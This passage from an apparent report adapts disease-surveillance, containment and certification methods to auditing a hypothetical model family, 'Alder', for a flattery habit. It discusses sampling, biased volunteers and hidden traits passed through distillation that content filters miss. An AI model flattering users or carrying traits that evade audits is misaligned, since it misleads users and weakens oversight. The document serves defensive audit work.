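The saving depends entirely on the factor of ten. If all the models carry the same risk, the surveillance sensitivity of the same 70 tests is only 43 percent. If the true factor is three, it is 76 percent. In many such surveys all 70 results would be clean, and the auditor would have no sign that the assumption was wrong.

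In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling to substantiate freedom* (2011), Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues dealt with this problem when planning surveys of Swiss cattle for two viral diseases. They asked 15 experts to estimate how much each factor raised a farm's risk, showed them the median answers and let them revise their own. For one of the diseases, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, the factors included importing cattle and being close to the border.

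The researchers planned to supplement these estimates with a random sample of 1,158 farms, large enough for a sensitivity of 90 percent. They added 83 of the riskiest farms, which had a 90 percent chance of revealing the infection by themselves. Both samples would miss it only 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent), so the combined sensitivity was 99 percent. This design needed 1,241 farms instead of the 2,259 in a purely random survey, and it cost 40 percent less. For enzootic bovine leucosis, whose risk factors the experts generally rated as weaker, the saving was only 8 percent.

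Alder's auditor could do the same with 187 random tests and 35 tests of higher-risk models. Each set has a sensitivity of about 78 percent, and together they have a sensitivity of 95 percent. If the higher-risk models turn out to be no riskier than the rest, the 222 tests still have a sensitivity of 83 percent.

The risk estimates should come from evidence about the family wherever possible, such as which of Alder's known descendants had the habit before anyone corrected them. This evidence can still be misleading because tests miss some cases, a problem that *Impact of Imperfect Disease Detection on the Identification of Risk Factors* describes for infections. In the blind trial, Alder's test found all 15 of the fine-tuned controls but only 12 of the 15 merged ones. An auditor who used the same test to estimate risk would underestimate the risk in merged models and test too few of them.

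### The probability of freedom

Surveillance sensitivity is the chance of finding a case if the habit is present. A company or regulator wants to know the chance that the habit is absent, given that the auditor found no case. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

probability of freedom = prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × (1 − surveillance sensitivity))

The prior is the probability of freedom before the survey. With a prior of 50 percent and a surveillance sensitivity of 95 percent, the probability of freedom after a survey that finds nothing is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 95.2 percent.

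The formula assumes that the family is either free of the habit or has it at the design prevalence. The 95.2 percent therefore does not rule out a family with only one or two affected models. In the table, the same surveys lead to very different conclusions depending on the prior.

| Surveillance sensitivity | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (70 targeted tests, if the risk is really equal) | 16% | 64% | 94% |
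| 80% | 36% | 83% | 98% |
| 95% | 69% | 95% | 99% |

A developer who starts out 90 percent sure that the behavior is gone can run a poor survey and still report a 94 percent probability of freedom. Watkins and colleagues used a prior of 50 percent for Australia and called it conservative, because the country had a long record without polio outbreaks. In Alder's family, the habit began in the original model and most descendants never received the correction, so a prior of 10 percent might be more reasonable unless somebody has since retrained or withdrawn those descendants. The auditor would then need about 640 clean tests to reach 95 percent. The certificate should state the surveillance sensitivity as well as the probability of freedom, so that readers can apply their own prior.

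Models missing from the auditor's list can matter just as much. Suppose the auditor can't find or can't test another 500 models, so that 1 percent of the whole family is 25 models. If 25 models still have the behavior, the value of the 348 clean tests depends on how many of those 25 were among the models the auditor could test.

| Affected models on the list | Affected models off the list | Surveillance sensitivity | Probability of freedom, from a 50% prior |
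|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 12 | 13 | 83% | 86% |
| 5 | 20 | 53% | 68% |
| 0 | 25 | 0% | 50% |

The first row assumes that missing models are no more likely to have the habit than listed ones. This may be too optimistic, because distilled students are the hardest relatives to find and can learn the habit from ordinary answers. The auditor can use two overlapping searches to estimate how many models are missing, but not how many of those flatter. If the auditor can't test at least a sample of the missing models, the certificate should cover only the 2,000 listed models.

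### Updating the probability over time

A certificate also goes out of date as people add models to the family. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the habit returns before the auditor's next survey. The probability of freedom falls from 95.2 percent to 0.952 × 0.95, or 90.5 percent, and this becomes the prior for the next round. If that round is also clean and has the same sensitivity, the probability rises to

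0.905 / (0.905 + 0.095 × 0.05) = 99.5 percent

More clean rounds add less and less, because between rounds the habit has another chance to return. Watkins and colleagues derived a formula for the level at which the probability stops rising:

highest probability of freedom = (1 − i/S) / (1 − i)

where i is the chance of reintroduction in each period and S is the surveillance sensitivity. For Alder, the limit is 99.7 percent. For polio in Australia, with i at 0.28 percent a month and an average S of 8.4 percent, it was 96.9 percent, however long the country went without finding a case.

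The polio study also shows how much the conclusion from repeated surveys depends on the design prevalence. The probability that Australia was free of polio started at 50 percent. Five years of clean results raised it to 96.9 percent with a design prevalence of one infection per 100,000 people, but only to 56.5 percent with one per million, or about 20 people in the country.

The chance of reintroduction is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Watkins and colleagues based their estimate on a single imported case detected in 30 years. The veterinary review calls such probabilities almost impossible to estimate from data and suggests treating them as beliefs. An auditor of models has slightly more evidence, because public model libraries record new arrivals. If 50 models join Alder's family between surveys and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reintroducing the behavior, the chance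 that at least one does is about 5 percent.

However, this step of the method doesn't fit a model family well. An imported virus can spread until it reaches the design prevalence, but a new model with the habit may remain the only one. Another random survey of 348 models would find that one model only about 14 percent of the time, not the 95 percent used in the calculation. With this correction, the probability that no model has the habit after the second clean round is about 95.4 percent, not 99.5 percent.

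The auditor can fix most of this by also testing every new model. Fifty extra tests would raise the figure to about 98.7 percent. New models built on untested ones deserve particular attention, since they may have inherited unwanted behavior that the first survey missed.

Test results also stay valid longer for models than for animals. OIE's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), a chapter of the animal health code from the organization now called WOAH, says that analysts should give older results less weight. A cow that tested negative last year may be infected today, but a weights file with the same hash is still the same model. The auditor can therefore keep its old results, unless the test has since improved, and use the second round to test models that the first one skipped.

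### Related models

*Quantitative evaluation of complex surveillance systems for pest and disease detection* applies the calculations that epidemiologists use for cattle to invasive plants and animals, crop pests and wildlife diseases. The arithmetic requires only countable units and a test with a known sensitivity, so it should work for models too. It is harder to tell whether its assumptions hold for them.

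Infected animals tend to cluster, and affected models probably do too, because they inherit the habit from common ancestors. Suppose Alder's family has 100 branches of 20 models each, and half the models in one branch flatter. An auditor who tests five models from every branch has a 94 percent chance of finding a case. Testing all the models in 25 randomly chosen branches takes the same 500 tests but has only a 25 percent chance of including the affected branch.

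Ausvet's *Stochastic analysis of 2-stage freedom survey data*, an online calculator from an animal health consultancy, handles this by taking two design prevalences as inputs: the share of clusters affected (here 1 in 100) and the share of units affected within each of those clusters (here half). This is a sensible fix for model families if the auditor's family tree is good enough to define the branches.

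By EFSA's formula, two surveys with 78 percent confidence each give 95 percent together, as in the mixed sample above. When the surveys cover different branches, the 95 percent applies only if the habit would be present in both. If it is in just one, only that branch's survey can find it, and the confidence is still 78 percent.

Relatedness causes a more serious problem when all the affected models have the same version of the habit. If the test can't detect that version in one of them, it may not detect it in any. Suppose all 20 affected models are in one branch, and the test has an 80 percent chance of working on their version and a 20 percent chance of failing on all of them. A survey of 348 random models then has a sensitivity of 78 percent instead of 95, and even testing the whole family can't raise it above 80.

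Testing more models won't fix this. The auditor has to use different kinds of tests, and should measure each one on controls made from several branches and in several ways. That raises the limit on how confident the auditor can be, but it can't rule out a version of the habit that none of the controls has.

An auditor might save work by testing a parent model and assuming that its children are similar. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* gives some support for this. In its experiments on 2,934 models, information about ancestry raised the correlation between predicted and actual benchmark scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. But specialized knowledge and complex reasoning stayed closer to the parent than the ability to follow instructions, which changed substantially with fine-tuning and merging. Flattery concerns how a model responds to its user, so it may change just as easily. If the parent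 passes, that is a reason to put its children in a lower-risk group, but not to skip testing them.

### False alarms and follow-up

The formulas also assume perfect specificity, meaning that a clean population never produces a positive result. No test achieves this, but veterinarians justify the assumption by investigating every positive until they confirm it or show it to be false. Under the OIE's general rule, one confirmed case at any prevalence ends the claim of freedom from disease.

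Alder's test flagged 3 of the 60 clean models in the blind trial. At that rate, a survey of 348 models from a perfectly clean family would produce about 17 positives, and the auditor would have to check whether each one was real. Polio investigators can rely on stool testing, which Watkins and colleagues describe as the gold standard, but there is no equivalent for flattery. The auditor can repeat the test with new messages and blind human graders, but the repeat can also be wrong.

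Follow-up might therefore clear models that have the habit, especially if the developer is hoping for a certificate. If it wrongly clears a quarter of them, the procedure's overall sensitivity falls from 80 to 60 percent, and the auditor needs 498 tests instead of 373.

The auditor can correct this by putting the positive controls and clean models through the complete procedure, including the follow-up, without telling the graders which is which. The sensitivity in the formula should be the share of positive controls that are still positive at the end. The auditor should also set the number of follow-up rounds beforehand, since almost any model will eventually pass if retested enough. An unresolved positive should prevent certification, because the formulas apply only when every final result is negative.

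### Owners who choose what is tested

Random sampling is hard when the auditor needs the owners' cooperation. Suppose the auditor invites volunteers and receives 348 of the 2,000 models. If owners of affected models are half as likely to volunteer as owners in general, the surveillance sensitivity falls from 95 to 76 percent. If they are a tenth as likely, it falls to 24 percent. This can happen even if the owners are honest, because a company that has never checked its model for flattery may be less interested in an audit.

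Under OIE's chapter, a non-random sample counts as representative only if the analyst weights it by risk and has scientific evidence for the weighting. Nobody has such evidence about the owners of language models. It would be better for the auditor to draw the sample from the full list, as the Swiss researchers could from a national database of cattle farms. The auditor doesn't need the owner's permission to test models with public weights, and an ordinary customer account is enough to run at least the message-based tests on models behind a company's service.

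Some owners of the selected models will refuse or fail to reply. Replacing their models with others would turn the random sample back into a sample of volunteers, so the auditor should publish the number of refusals and leave those models out of the count of clean tests. If 35 of the 348 owners refuse and their models are as likely to be affected as the rest, the surveillance sensitivity falls only slightly, to about 93 percent, but it falls to zero if every affected model belongs to an owner who would refuse.

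The auditor can't determine by calculation which of those two cases is true. The auditor must either get access to the models, perhaps through a license that requires owners to accept random audits, or limit the certificate to models whose owners agreed to such audits before the sample was drawn.

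## Securing or destroying what could start it again

The last wild case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught the disease and died. Her mother, who also caught it but survived, is the last person known to have had smallpox, according to *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023*. The virus came from a laboratory, one floor below Parker's department, where researchers were still growing it for experiments.

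Smallpox had already escaped from the same laboratory in 1966 and from one in London in 1973, according to Mortimer's (2018) review of a book about the outbreak. The official inquiry concluded that air ducts had carried the virus upstairs to Parker. A close observer later suggested that she had gone into the laboratory herself. In either case, a stored supply of the virus brought smallpox back after vaccination had removed it from the population.

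A model family can fail in the same way. Every model in use might pass its tests while the original Alder is still on a backup drive and a million of its answers are in a folder of training data. An engineer who uses either next year could start the habit again. The company therefore needs containment as well as testing, which means finding these sources and destroying or securing them.

### Stored viruses

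In July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a shared cold room near Washington and found unclaimed cardboard boxes holding 327 glass vials, mostly from the 1940s to the 1960s. Six were labeled as smallpox virus. The FDA (2016) found that it had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories when the world declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and that no single person was responsible for everything in the cold room. An independent panel never worked out who had left the boxes there, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*.

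Scientists asked to list their own samples would probably have missed these vials, because nobody there knew about them. The FDA now requires departing scientists to hand over or destroy dangerous samples, and it makes one person responsible for each storage unit. An AI company could apply the same rules to its shared drives.

Rinderpest, a cattle disease, is the only other infection ever eradicated. When officials declared the world free of it in 2011, 44 laboratories in 35 countries still reported having the virus. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the total had fallen to 14 laboratories in 12 countries by 2021. Several laboratory directors didn't know exactly what was in their stocks. A program called Sequence and Destroy records each sample's genome before the sample is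 destroyed, to make destruction easier to accept.

One approved laboratory unexpectedly found rinderpest in a sample of a related virus. The contamination probably happened in the late 1990s, when staff were working with both viruses at the same time. Good records make it much easier to find out how far such contamination has spread. According to its records, the laboratory had never shared the sample, so it could limit its search to other samples from the same period. It then destroyed everything contaminated.

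The rules have become stricter since then. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution, counts only vaccines and the material for making them as essential, and says that laboratories should destroy the rest. The eight approved facilities must log everything that enters or leaves and pay for their own inspections.

Polio containment is a much larger job, and it is still unfinished. Countries survey their laboratories, record any poliovirus they find, and then destroy it or transfer it to a few facilities that have a good reason to keep it. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's (GPEI) *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* shows that the number of these facilities fell from 102 in 30 countries in 2018 to 71 in 21 countries in October 2025. South Africa left the list by destroying its stocks.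 By August 2026 there were 70 facilities in 20 countries, according to GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026).

Only ten of the 70 facilities had full containment certificates, which all are supposed to have by the end of 2026. Fifty had not got past the first of three stages. The Global Commission, which will decide whether to certify eradication, complained in November 2025 that it had no information on containment at the 22 US facilities and that Romania had no authority to oversee its one facility.

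Some laboratories may have poliovirus without knowing it, for example in old stool samples collected where the virus was circulating. A current British survey covers both these laboratories and those that knowingly store the virus. It is the country's first since 2001–2002, according to the UK government's *Global Polio Eradication programme*.

The Commission has said since 2018 that it should certify eradication only when all the wild virus in designated facilities is secure. In 2023 it recommended adding criteria for completed surveys and inventories, as GPEI's *Key recommendations of the Global Commission* (2025) records. These criteria are sensible because certifying that 70 facilities are secure would mean little if nobody had checked whether others held the virus. To limit the work, the Commission advises resurveying a prioritized list of laboratories each year instead of all of them.

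### What could restart the habit

The table lists the equivalents for Alder. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and developers usually save many during training.

| Source | How to find it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoints | Training logs, and scans of drives and backups for matching files | Delete all but a few secured reference copies |
| Public copies | File hashes and weight comparisons in public libraries | Delete its own; ask libraries to remove or label the others |
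| Adapters | The base model named in the adapter's settings | Replace the base model and test again; label adapters that belong to others |
| Reward models | Scores for matched pairs of flattering and honest answers | Replace them, and test every model trained with them |
| Stored outputs | Generation logs, dataset records and dates | Delete or quarantine its own; label public datasets |

Adapters are sometimes easy to repair, because the habit may be in the base model and not in the adapter. Before its maker merged it into other weights, Alder-Med's adapter was a small separate file that users loaded on top of Alder. They could load it on top of Alder-Fixed instead. Somebody would need to test the new combination, though, because the adapter learned to work with the old weights and its own training data may have contained flattery. If the developer put the corrected weights at Alder's old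 address, many adapters would start using them automatically. That would also change other people's products, so the developer should announce it first.

A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, and training pushes the main model toward answers with higher scores. If Alder's reward model gives flattering answers higher scores, a new model trained with it can learn to flatter, even if the new model has no connection with Alder's weights or answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI removed the signal, but its next model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

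Alder's stored outputs are the hardest source to contain because they are ordinary text that people copy freely. They include chat logs, training sets Alder wrote, its choices between pairs of answers, and any probabilities it assigned to another model's text. Several teams may have copies under names that don't mention Alder.

Text collected from the web is like the old stool samples. If it was collected after Alder's release, it may contain Alder's answers even if nobody can identify them. Text collected before the release can't contain them, so the collection date is useful even without other records. However, an earlier date doesn't rule out answers from older models with the same habit.

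The auditor also has a reason to keep some of these sources. The original Alder is a positive control, and the auditor needs a checkpoint from before the flattery to build never-trained controls. The blind test in the protocol for Alder-Law added 60 more models deliberately made to flatter. Like Birmingham's laboratory stocks, these models carry a risk of accidental release, since a careless upload could let one out. The company should keep them under access controls with a named owner, log each use, and delete any that future tests won't need.

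### Cleaning the training data

Deleting the flattering responses from stored outputs may not be enough, because filtered data can still carry a hidden trait, like the owl preference that Vo and colleagues followed through ten generations. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) found a similar effect with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher raised students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

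Scrambling the data may not help either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher started a list with each number. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

Another approach is to estimate which training examples caused the behavior and remove them. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on preferences for three animals in each of three models. Their best general method ranks each example by comparing the weight change it would cause with the change that would make the model name the animal. Training a Qwen model only on the lowest-ranked examples brought its preference for dogs below the original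 level. The method worked less well for elephants, and in an OLMo model, ranking whole examples was almost useless except for dogs. The researchers could not explain the differences.

Ignoring individual tokens during training worked better than removing whole examples, but the strongest method needed several teachers with different preferences to show which tokens mattered. These methods also require the developer to know which behavior to look for, a limitation that *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds in existing ways of preventing hidden transfer. Alder's developer knows about the flattery, but would need a different method for a fault that nobody has noticed.

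Excluding data by origin avoids this problem. The developer quarantines everything Alder wrote, scored or ranked, whatever it contains. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that produced it, may still work where content filters fail.

Suppose the company has a million of Alder's answers, 10 percent of them flattering. A content filter that catches 95 percent of the flattering ones leaves 5,000 of them, along with 900,000 other answers that might carry a hidden signal. If the company can instead use its records to identify and exclude 98 percent of Alder's answers, 20,000 remain, of which about 2,000 are flattering. Applying the content filter to those 20,000 leaves about 100 flattering answers and 18,000 others.

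If the records were incomplete and covered only half of the answers, excluding by origin would leave 500,000, including 50,000 flattering ones, ten times as many as the content filter alone would leave. The company should use both filters and estimate how many records are missing, for example by checking a random sample of its datasets by hand.

### Changing the base model or starting again

Hidden traits usually pass best between models with the same base, so the developer could use Alder's old answers to train a model with a different base. Blank and colleagues tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo models through numbers and found no transfer in either direction. However, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that transfer across models was much weaker but still possible.

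Tang and colleagues looked for exceptions by training thousands of small students across many settings. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and by how much.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
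| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Different size of Pythia model | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

A different base model therefore greatly reduces the risk in most cases, but it isn't a reliable barrier. The largest rises came from a wide search through training settings, so they show what is possible rather than what a developer should expect. All the models were also much smaller than a typical commercial chatbot. A new base model gives no protection against openly flattering answers, since any student model can learn from those.

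The same study tested distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token. Reusing a few hundred texts produced about 90 percent as much transfer as using 20,000. A small file of Alder's probabilities could therefore transfer more than its size suggests, and a filter that looks for text written by Alder may find none.

The developer can remove the habit from the starting weights by going back to a checkpoint saved before the flattery appeared and repeating the later training with different data and a different reward model. The habit will return if the new data or the new reward model is still contaminated. The checkpoint itself may also be contaminated if its web data included answers from earlier flattering models.

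### What it costs

The cost of retraining depends mostly on how far back the developer has to go. A common estimate puts the number of calculations at six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If Alder has 7 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens, that is

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²²

Training Alder from the beginning would take about 58,000 hours on a chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations per second, and would cost about $117,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. If the flattery appeared only in the last 20 billion tokens, repeating that part would cost about $1,200. These figures cover only the computing for one successful run of a small model, not staff, data or failed attempts. A leading company's largest model would cost far more.

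| Option | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by content | Missed flattery and hidden signals | Running a classifier over the data |
| Trace influential examples | Varies unpredictably between models and traits | Heavy computation for every example |
| Exclude by origin | Outputs with missing or wrong records | Lost training data, and permanent record-keeping |
| Change the base model | Open flattery, and sometimes a hidden signal | A new base model and all later training |
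| Retrain from a clean checkpoint | Anything left in the data or reward model | Repeating the later training |

These costs don't include retraining the descendants. The maker of Alder-Law would have to repeat its legal training on a corrected base, and every other maker whose model has the habit would have to repeat its own training. Some will have lost their training data or moved on to other work. The company could offer to pay for their computing. For fine-tuned models, that might be cheaper than repeated audits.

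Losing a model also hurts some companies more than others. Discussing an order that forced one company to delete its models, LexBlog puts the sunk computing costs at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. It argues that large companies can absorb the loss and rebuild within weeks, while smaller competitors often can't.

### Orders to delete models

Governments have already made companies destroy models, but because of how the companies got their data, not how the models behaved. The best-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company used customers' photos to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses under a different name, according to JOLT Digest. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, along with face data it had used without consent.

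Everalbum also had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric data. The law firm Skadden (2021) called this a first for the FTC. But Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* notes that a 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had already covered algorithms and equations.

The FTC required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order also imposed twenty years of reporting and compliance duties, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*. A sworn statement gives a company a strong reason not to lie, but it can't reveal a copy that the company has forgotten. For example, the FDA could have sworn in good faith that it had no smallpox virus until forgotten vials were found in July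 2014.

It is less clear which derived models such an order covers. If the data had been used to train Alder, "in whole or in part" would seem to cover Alder-Law, which contains Alder's weights. Sprig is a harder case, because it learned only from another model's answers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) listed whether the duty extends to derived models among the questions that the Everalbum order left open. The order applied to Everalbum itself, so it would not automatically have bound a customer with its own copy.

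Later cases used the same remedy. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled with the FTC over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from children without their parents' consent. WW had to destroy the algorithms it had built with that data and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete both images from its facial recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Of these requirements, the duty to notify third parties would help most with a model family, although it wouldn't prove that they had deleted anything.

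These orders are a useful precedent because they depended on where a model came from, so the FTC didn't have to show that every model built on the data misbehaved. A contract or license for a future Alder could likewise require any developer who builds on it to replace the old weights after a recall notice. To make compliance easier to check, the company could publish the hashes of the recalled files and ask each developer for a sworn list of everywhere it had stored them. An outside inspector could then search a random sample of those developers' drives, including backups.

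### Copies that nobody can recall

Alder's weights are public. The developer can remove its own page and ask libraries to take down other copies, but it can't delete files from other people's computers. It usually can't find out who has a copy either, because download records don't show who received one later.

Libraries could use hashes and weight comparisons to block or label new uploads of the old Alder, but they would miss students like Sprig and copies that people share privately.

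The habit could also return after every copy was destroyed. In 2017 researchers rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from its genetic sequence. Someone with Alder's training data and settings could likewise train a similar model, and people can teach flattery to an unrelated model without that data or those settings.

A certificate can still be precise about the copies within reach. Alder's might state that on a given date the company had destroyed every copy in its own storage except the listed controls, that an inspector had searched its drives and backups, and that the named libraries offered no unlabeled copy of the original weights. It should also state that an unknown number of people still have those weights, and that any model they build from them is uncertified until somebody tests it.

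## Deciding when to declare the behavior gone

The auditor now has a clean survey and a record of what the company destroyed, but an unknown number of old copies remain on other people's disks. Another round of tests would always add a little confidence, so someone has to decide when to stop testing and sign.

For polio, the Global Certification Commission (GCC) makes that decision. It uses a World Health Organization (WHO) definition in which certification means a high degree of certainty that specific criteria have been met. This is a weaker claim than certainty that the disease is gone, and it makes choosing the criteria the hard part.

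### Smallpox and rinderpest

To be certified free of smallpox, a country had to go at least two years without a case while health workers kept searching. Independent experts then checked each country against criteria fixed in advance and reported to WHO's Director-General and its governing assembly, as Datta and colleagues describe. The last natural case was in October 1977, and the experts signed the global certificate in December 1979. In between, WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a case that proved to be smallpox. Alder's developer could likewise pay anyone who finds a descendant that still flatters. Even false reports would be useful, because they would show that people were looking.

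Declaring the cattle disease rinderpest gone took longer. Vets found the last known outbreak in 2001, and the global declaration came in 2011, after countries had each submitted their evidence to the World Organisation for Animal Health. The countries first had to stop vaccinating, because a vaccinated cow carries much the same antibodies as one that has recovered from the infection. Vets could get a clear answer only from animals born after vaccination ended. A system prompt against flattery causes the opposite problem for an auditor, because it can make a model that tends to flatter look clean.

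### How polio certification works

The GCC's original criteria for certifying that wild polio was eradicated were three years without the virus in people or sewage, surveillance good enough to have found it, and secure storage of laboratory stocks.

The surveillance standard is the most useful part for anyone certifying models. Polio paralyzes only a few of the people it infects, and several other illnesses that occur everywhere cause the same sudden limpness. A country that reports none of those other illnesses therefore isn't searching thoroughly. The GCC expects each country to find at least one case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15. In at least 80 percent of cases, it also expects health workers to collect stool samples within 14 days and get them to the laboratory in good condition. A country with 10 million children under 15 should find at least 100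 cases a year. If it finds only 20, it would probably miss most polio cases too.

Some countries far exceed the minimum. Pakistan found 18.3 cases per 100,000 children in 2022, according to GPEI's *Report from the Twenty-third Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2023).

A national committee compiles each country's evidence on polio in a dossier and updates it every year. According to Datta and colleagues, the dossier includes paralysis figures, laboratory results, vaccination coverage, outbreak plans and the areas that reported nothing. The committee can't certify its own country. A regional commission certifies the whole region at once, and the chairs of the six regional commissions make up the Global Certification Commission (GCC). Five regions have been certified, most recently Africa in 2020. The sixth, the Eastern Mediterranean, includes Afghanistan and Pakistan, where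 wild polio still spreads.

The GCC replaced the three-year rule in June 2022, though GPEI's public web page *Polio Certification* still gives it. The rule was adapted from the smallpox rule to allow for polio infections that cause no paralysis. GPEI's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the GCC* (2022) says that it had "little scientific basis", although later modeling suggested that the length was about right. Three independent modeling groups found that a shorter wait could be justified where surveillance was good.

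The new rule for the remaining type of wild poliovirus requires at least two years without the virus, and longer if the GCC has doubts. The commission considers the quality of surveillance, the groups it reaches poorly, and the genetics of the last known viruses. The change hasn't brought certification closer. In GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification*, from November 2025, the GCC called an end to transmission by the close of 2026 "highly unlikely" and said that even then, certification could not come before 2029.

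The wait depends so heavily on surveillance because waiting helps only by giving people time to collect evidence. GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-sixth Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* describes a model of polio outbreaks caused by virus descended from the type 2 vaccine. Nigeria tests sewage widely, so three years without a detection there might give more than 95 percent confidence that an outbreak was over. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would need more than twice as long. South Sudan might need longer still, because its sewage testing covers less than 1 percent of the population.

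### Two mistakes to learn from

By August 2016, Nigeria had gone about two years without a case of wild polio, and WHO had taken it off the list of endemic countries. Then the virus turned up again in the northeast, with four cases by October. It had been spreading for years in parts of Borno state that health workers couldn't reach because of the war with Boko Haram. Africa is the only region that has had to restart the three-year wait for certification.

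The two-year minimum that the GCC later adopted would barely have prevented a mistake in Nigeria. Certifiers would have had to rely on the rule's other conditions, especially the one about people whom surveillance doesn't reach. For Alder, the equivalent of Borno might be a branch of the family whose owners all refused to take part, or a language in which nobody ran the tests.

A second kind of test can show that a problem persists when the first suggests it is gone. Pakistan recorded no paralysis from wild polio for 14 months in 2021 and 2022, and then had 20 cases in six months. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative notes that sewage samples from the same area had kept testing positive for a year before those cases.

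The other mistake followed a correct certificate. Wild poliovirus type 2 last appeared in 1999, and the GCC declared it eradicated in September 2015. The oral vaccine contains weakened live virus, which can spread from child to child and, where few children are immune, regain the ability to paralyze. With the wild type gone, using the type 2 oral vaccine seemed riskier than stopping, so countries removed it from routine vaccination in April 2016.

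Vaccine-derived type 2 then spread among children who had no immunity to it. By October 2023 it had appeared in 52 countries and paralyzed more than 3,100 people, according to the GCC. Most of those cases came from new strains that emerged when countries used the type 2 vaccine again to fight outbreaks. WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* counted 378 cases in 2019 and 409 in roughly the first nine months of 2020. There were 448 in 2024 and 161 in 2025 by mid-November. The GCC concluded that vaccine-derived polioviruses have in effect replaced wild ones in Africa.

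A certificate for Alder could also be correct but unhelpful. If it covered only praise, it would still be true of models that had learned to leave out a plan's flaws instead. Alder's definition does include omitted flaws, but nobody can list in advance every behavior that might replace the original one, so the auditor should also look for new faults in the corrected models.

The withdrawal also shows that what people stop doing after certification matters. GPEI now wants five conditions met before countries give up the remaining oral vaccines. They include two years without a persistent outbreak of vaccine-derived type 1 or 3 virus, an emergency vaccine stockpile, and at least two routine doses of the injected vaccine, which contains no live virus, in every country. If Alder's developer wants to drop its prompt against flattery or stop monitoring complaints, it should do so gradually and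 keep the means to reverse the decision.

### Weighing another search against a mistake

People who eradicate pests also have to decide when to stop. In New Zealand, wild brushtail possums carry bovine tuberculosis and can infect cattle. *A novel approach to assess the probability of disease eradication* (Anderson, Ramsey and colleagues, 2013) puts the country's spending on the disease at NZ$82 million a year. If officials stop killing possums too early, the disease returns to farms, but if they continue after it is gone, they waste money on killing healthy animals.

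The method counts even an empty trap as evidence, weighted by the trap's chance of catching an infected possum that lived nearby. It also uses evidence from wild pigs, ferrets and deer, which catch the disease from possums but do little to sustain it. An auditor might use distilled student models in a similar way, since a public student could reveal the behavior in a private teacher model that the auditor can't test.

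*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* gives the general rule for choosing how much to search. The best program has the lowest

total cost = cost of searching + (chance of a wrong declaration × cost of a wrong declaration)

A well-known application is the removal of feral pigs from Santa Cruz Island, off California. Hunters killed about 5,000 pigs there in 2005 and 2006 and then stopped finding any. In *Quantifying Eradication Success*, Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009) used the hunting records to estimate how likely a search was to find a surviving pig, then used that estimate to work out how much more searching was worthwhile.

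An example with invented numbers shows how this works. After the last kill, there is a 20 percent chance that some pigs remain. A helicopter survey costs $50,000 and has a 50 percent chance of finding them if they are there. Declaring success while pigs remain would cost $3 million, because they would breed and the hunt would have to start again. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of removing any pigs the survey finds.

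| Surveys | Chance that pigs remain and every survey misses them | Expected cost of a wrong declaration | Cost of surveys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| 1 | 10% | $300,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| 2 | 5% | $150,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
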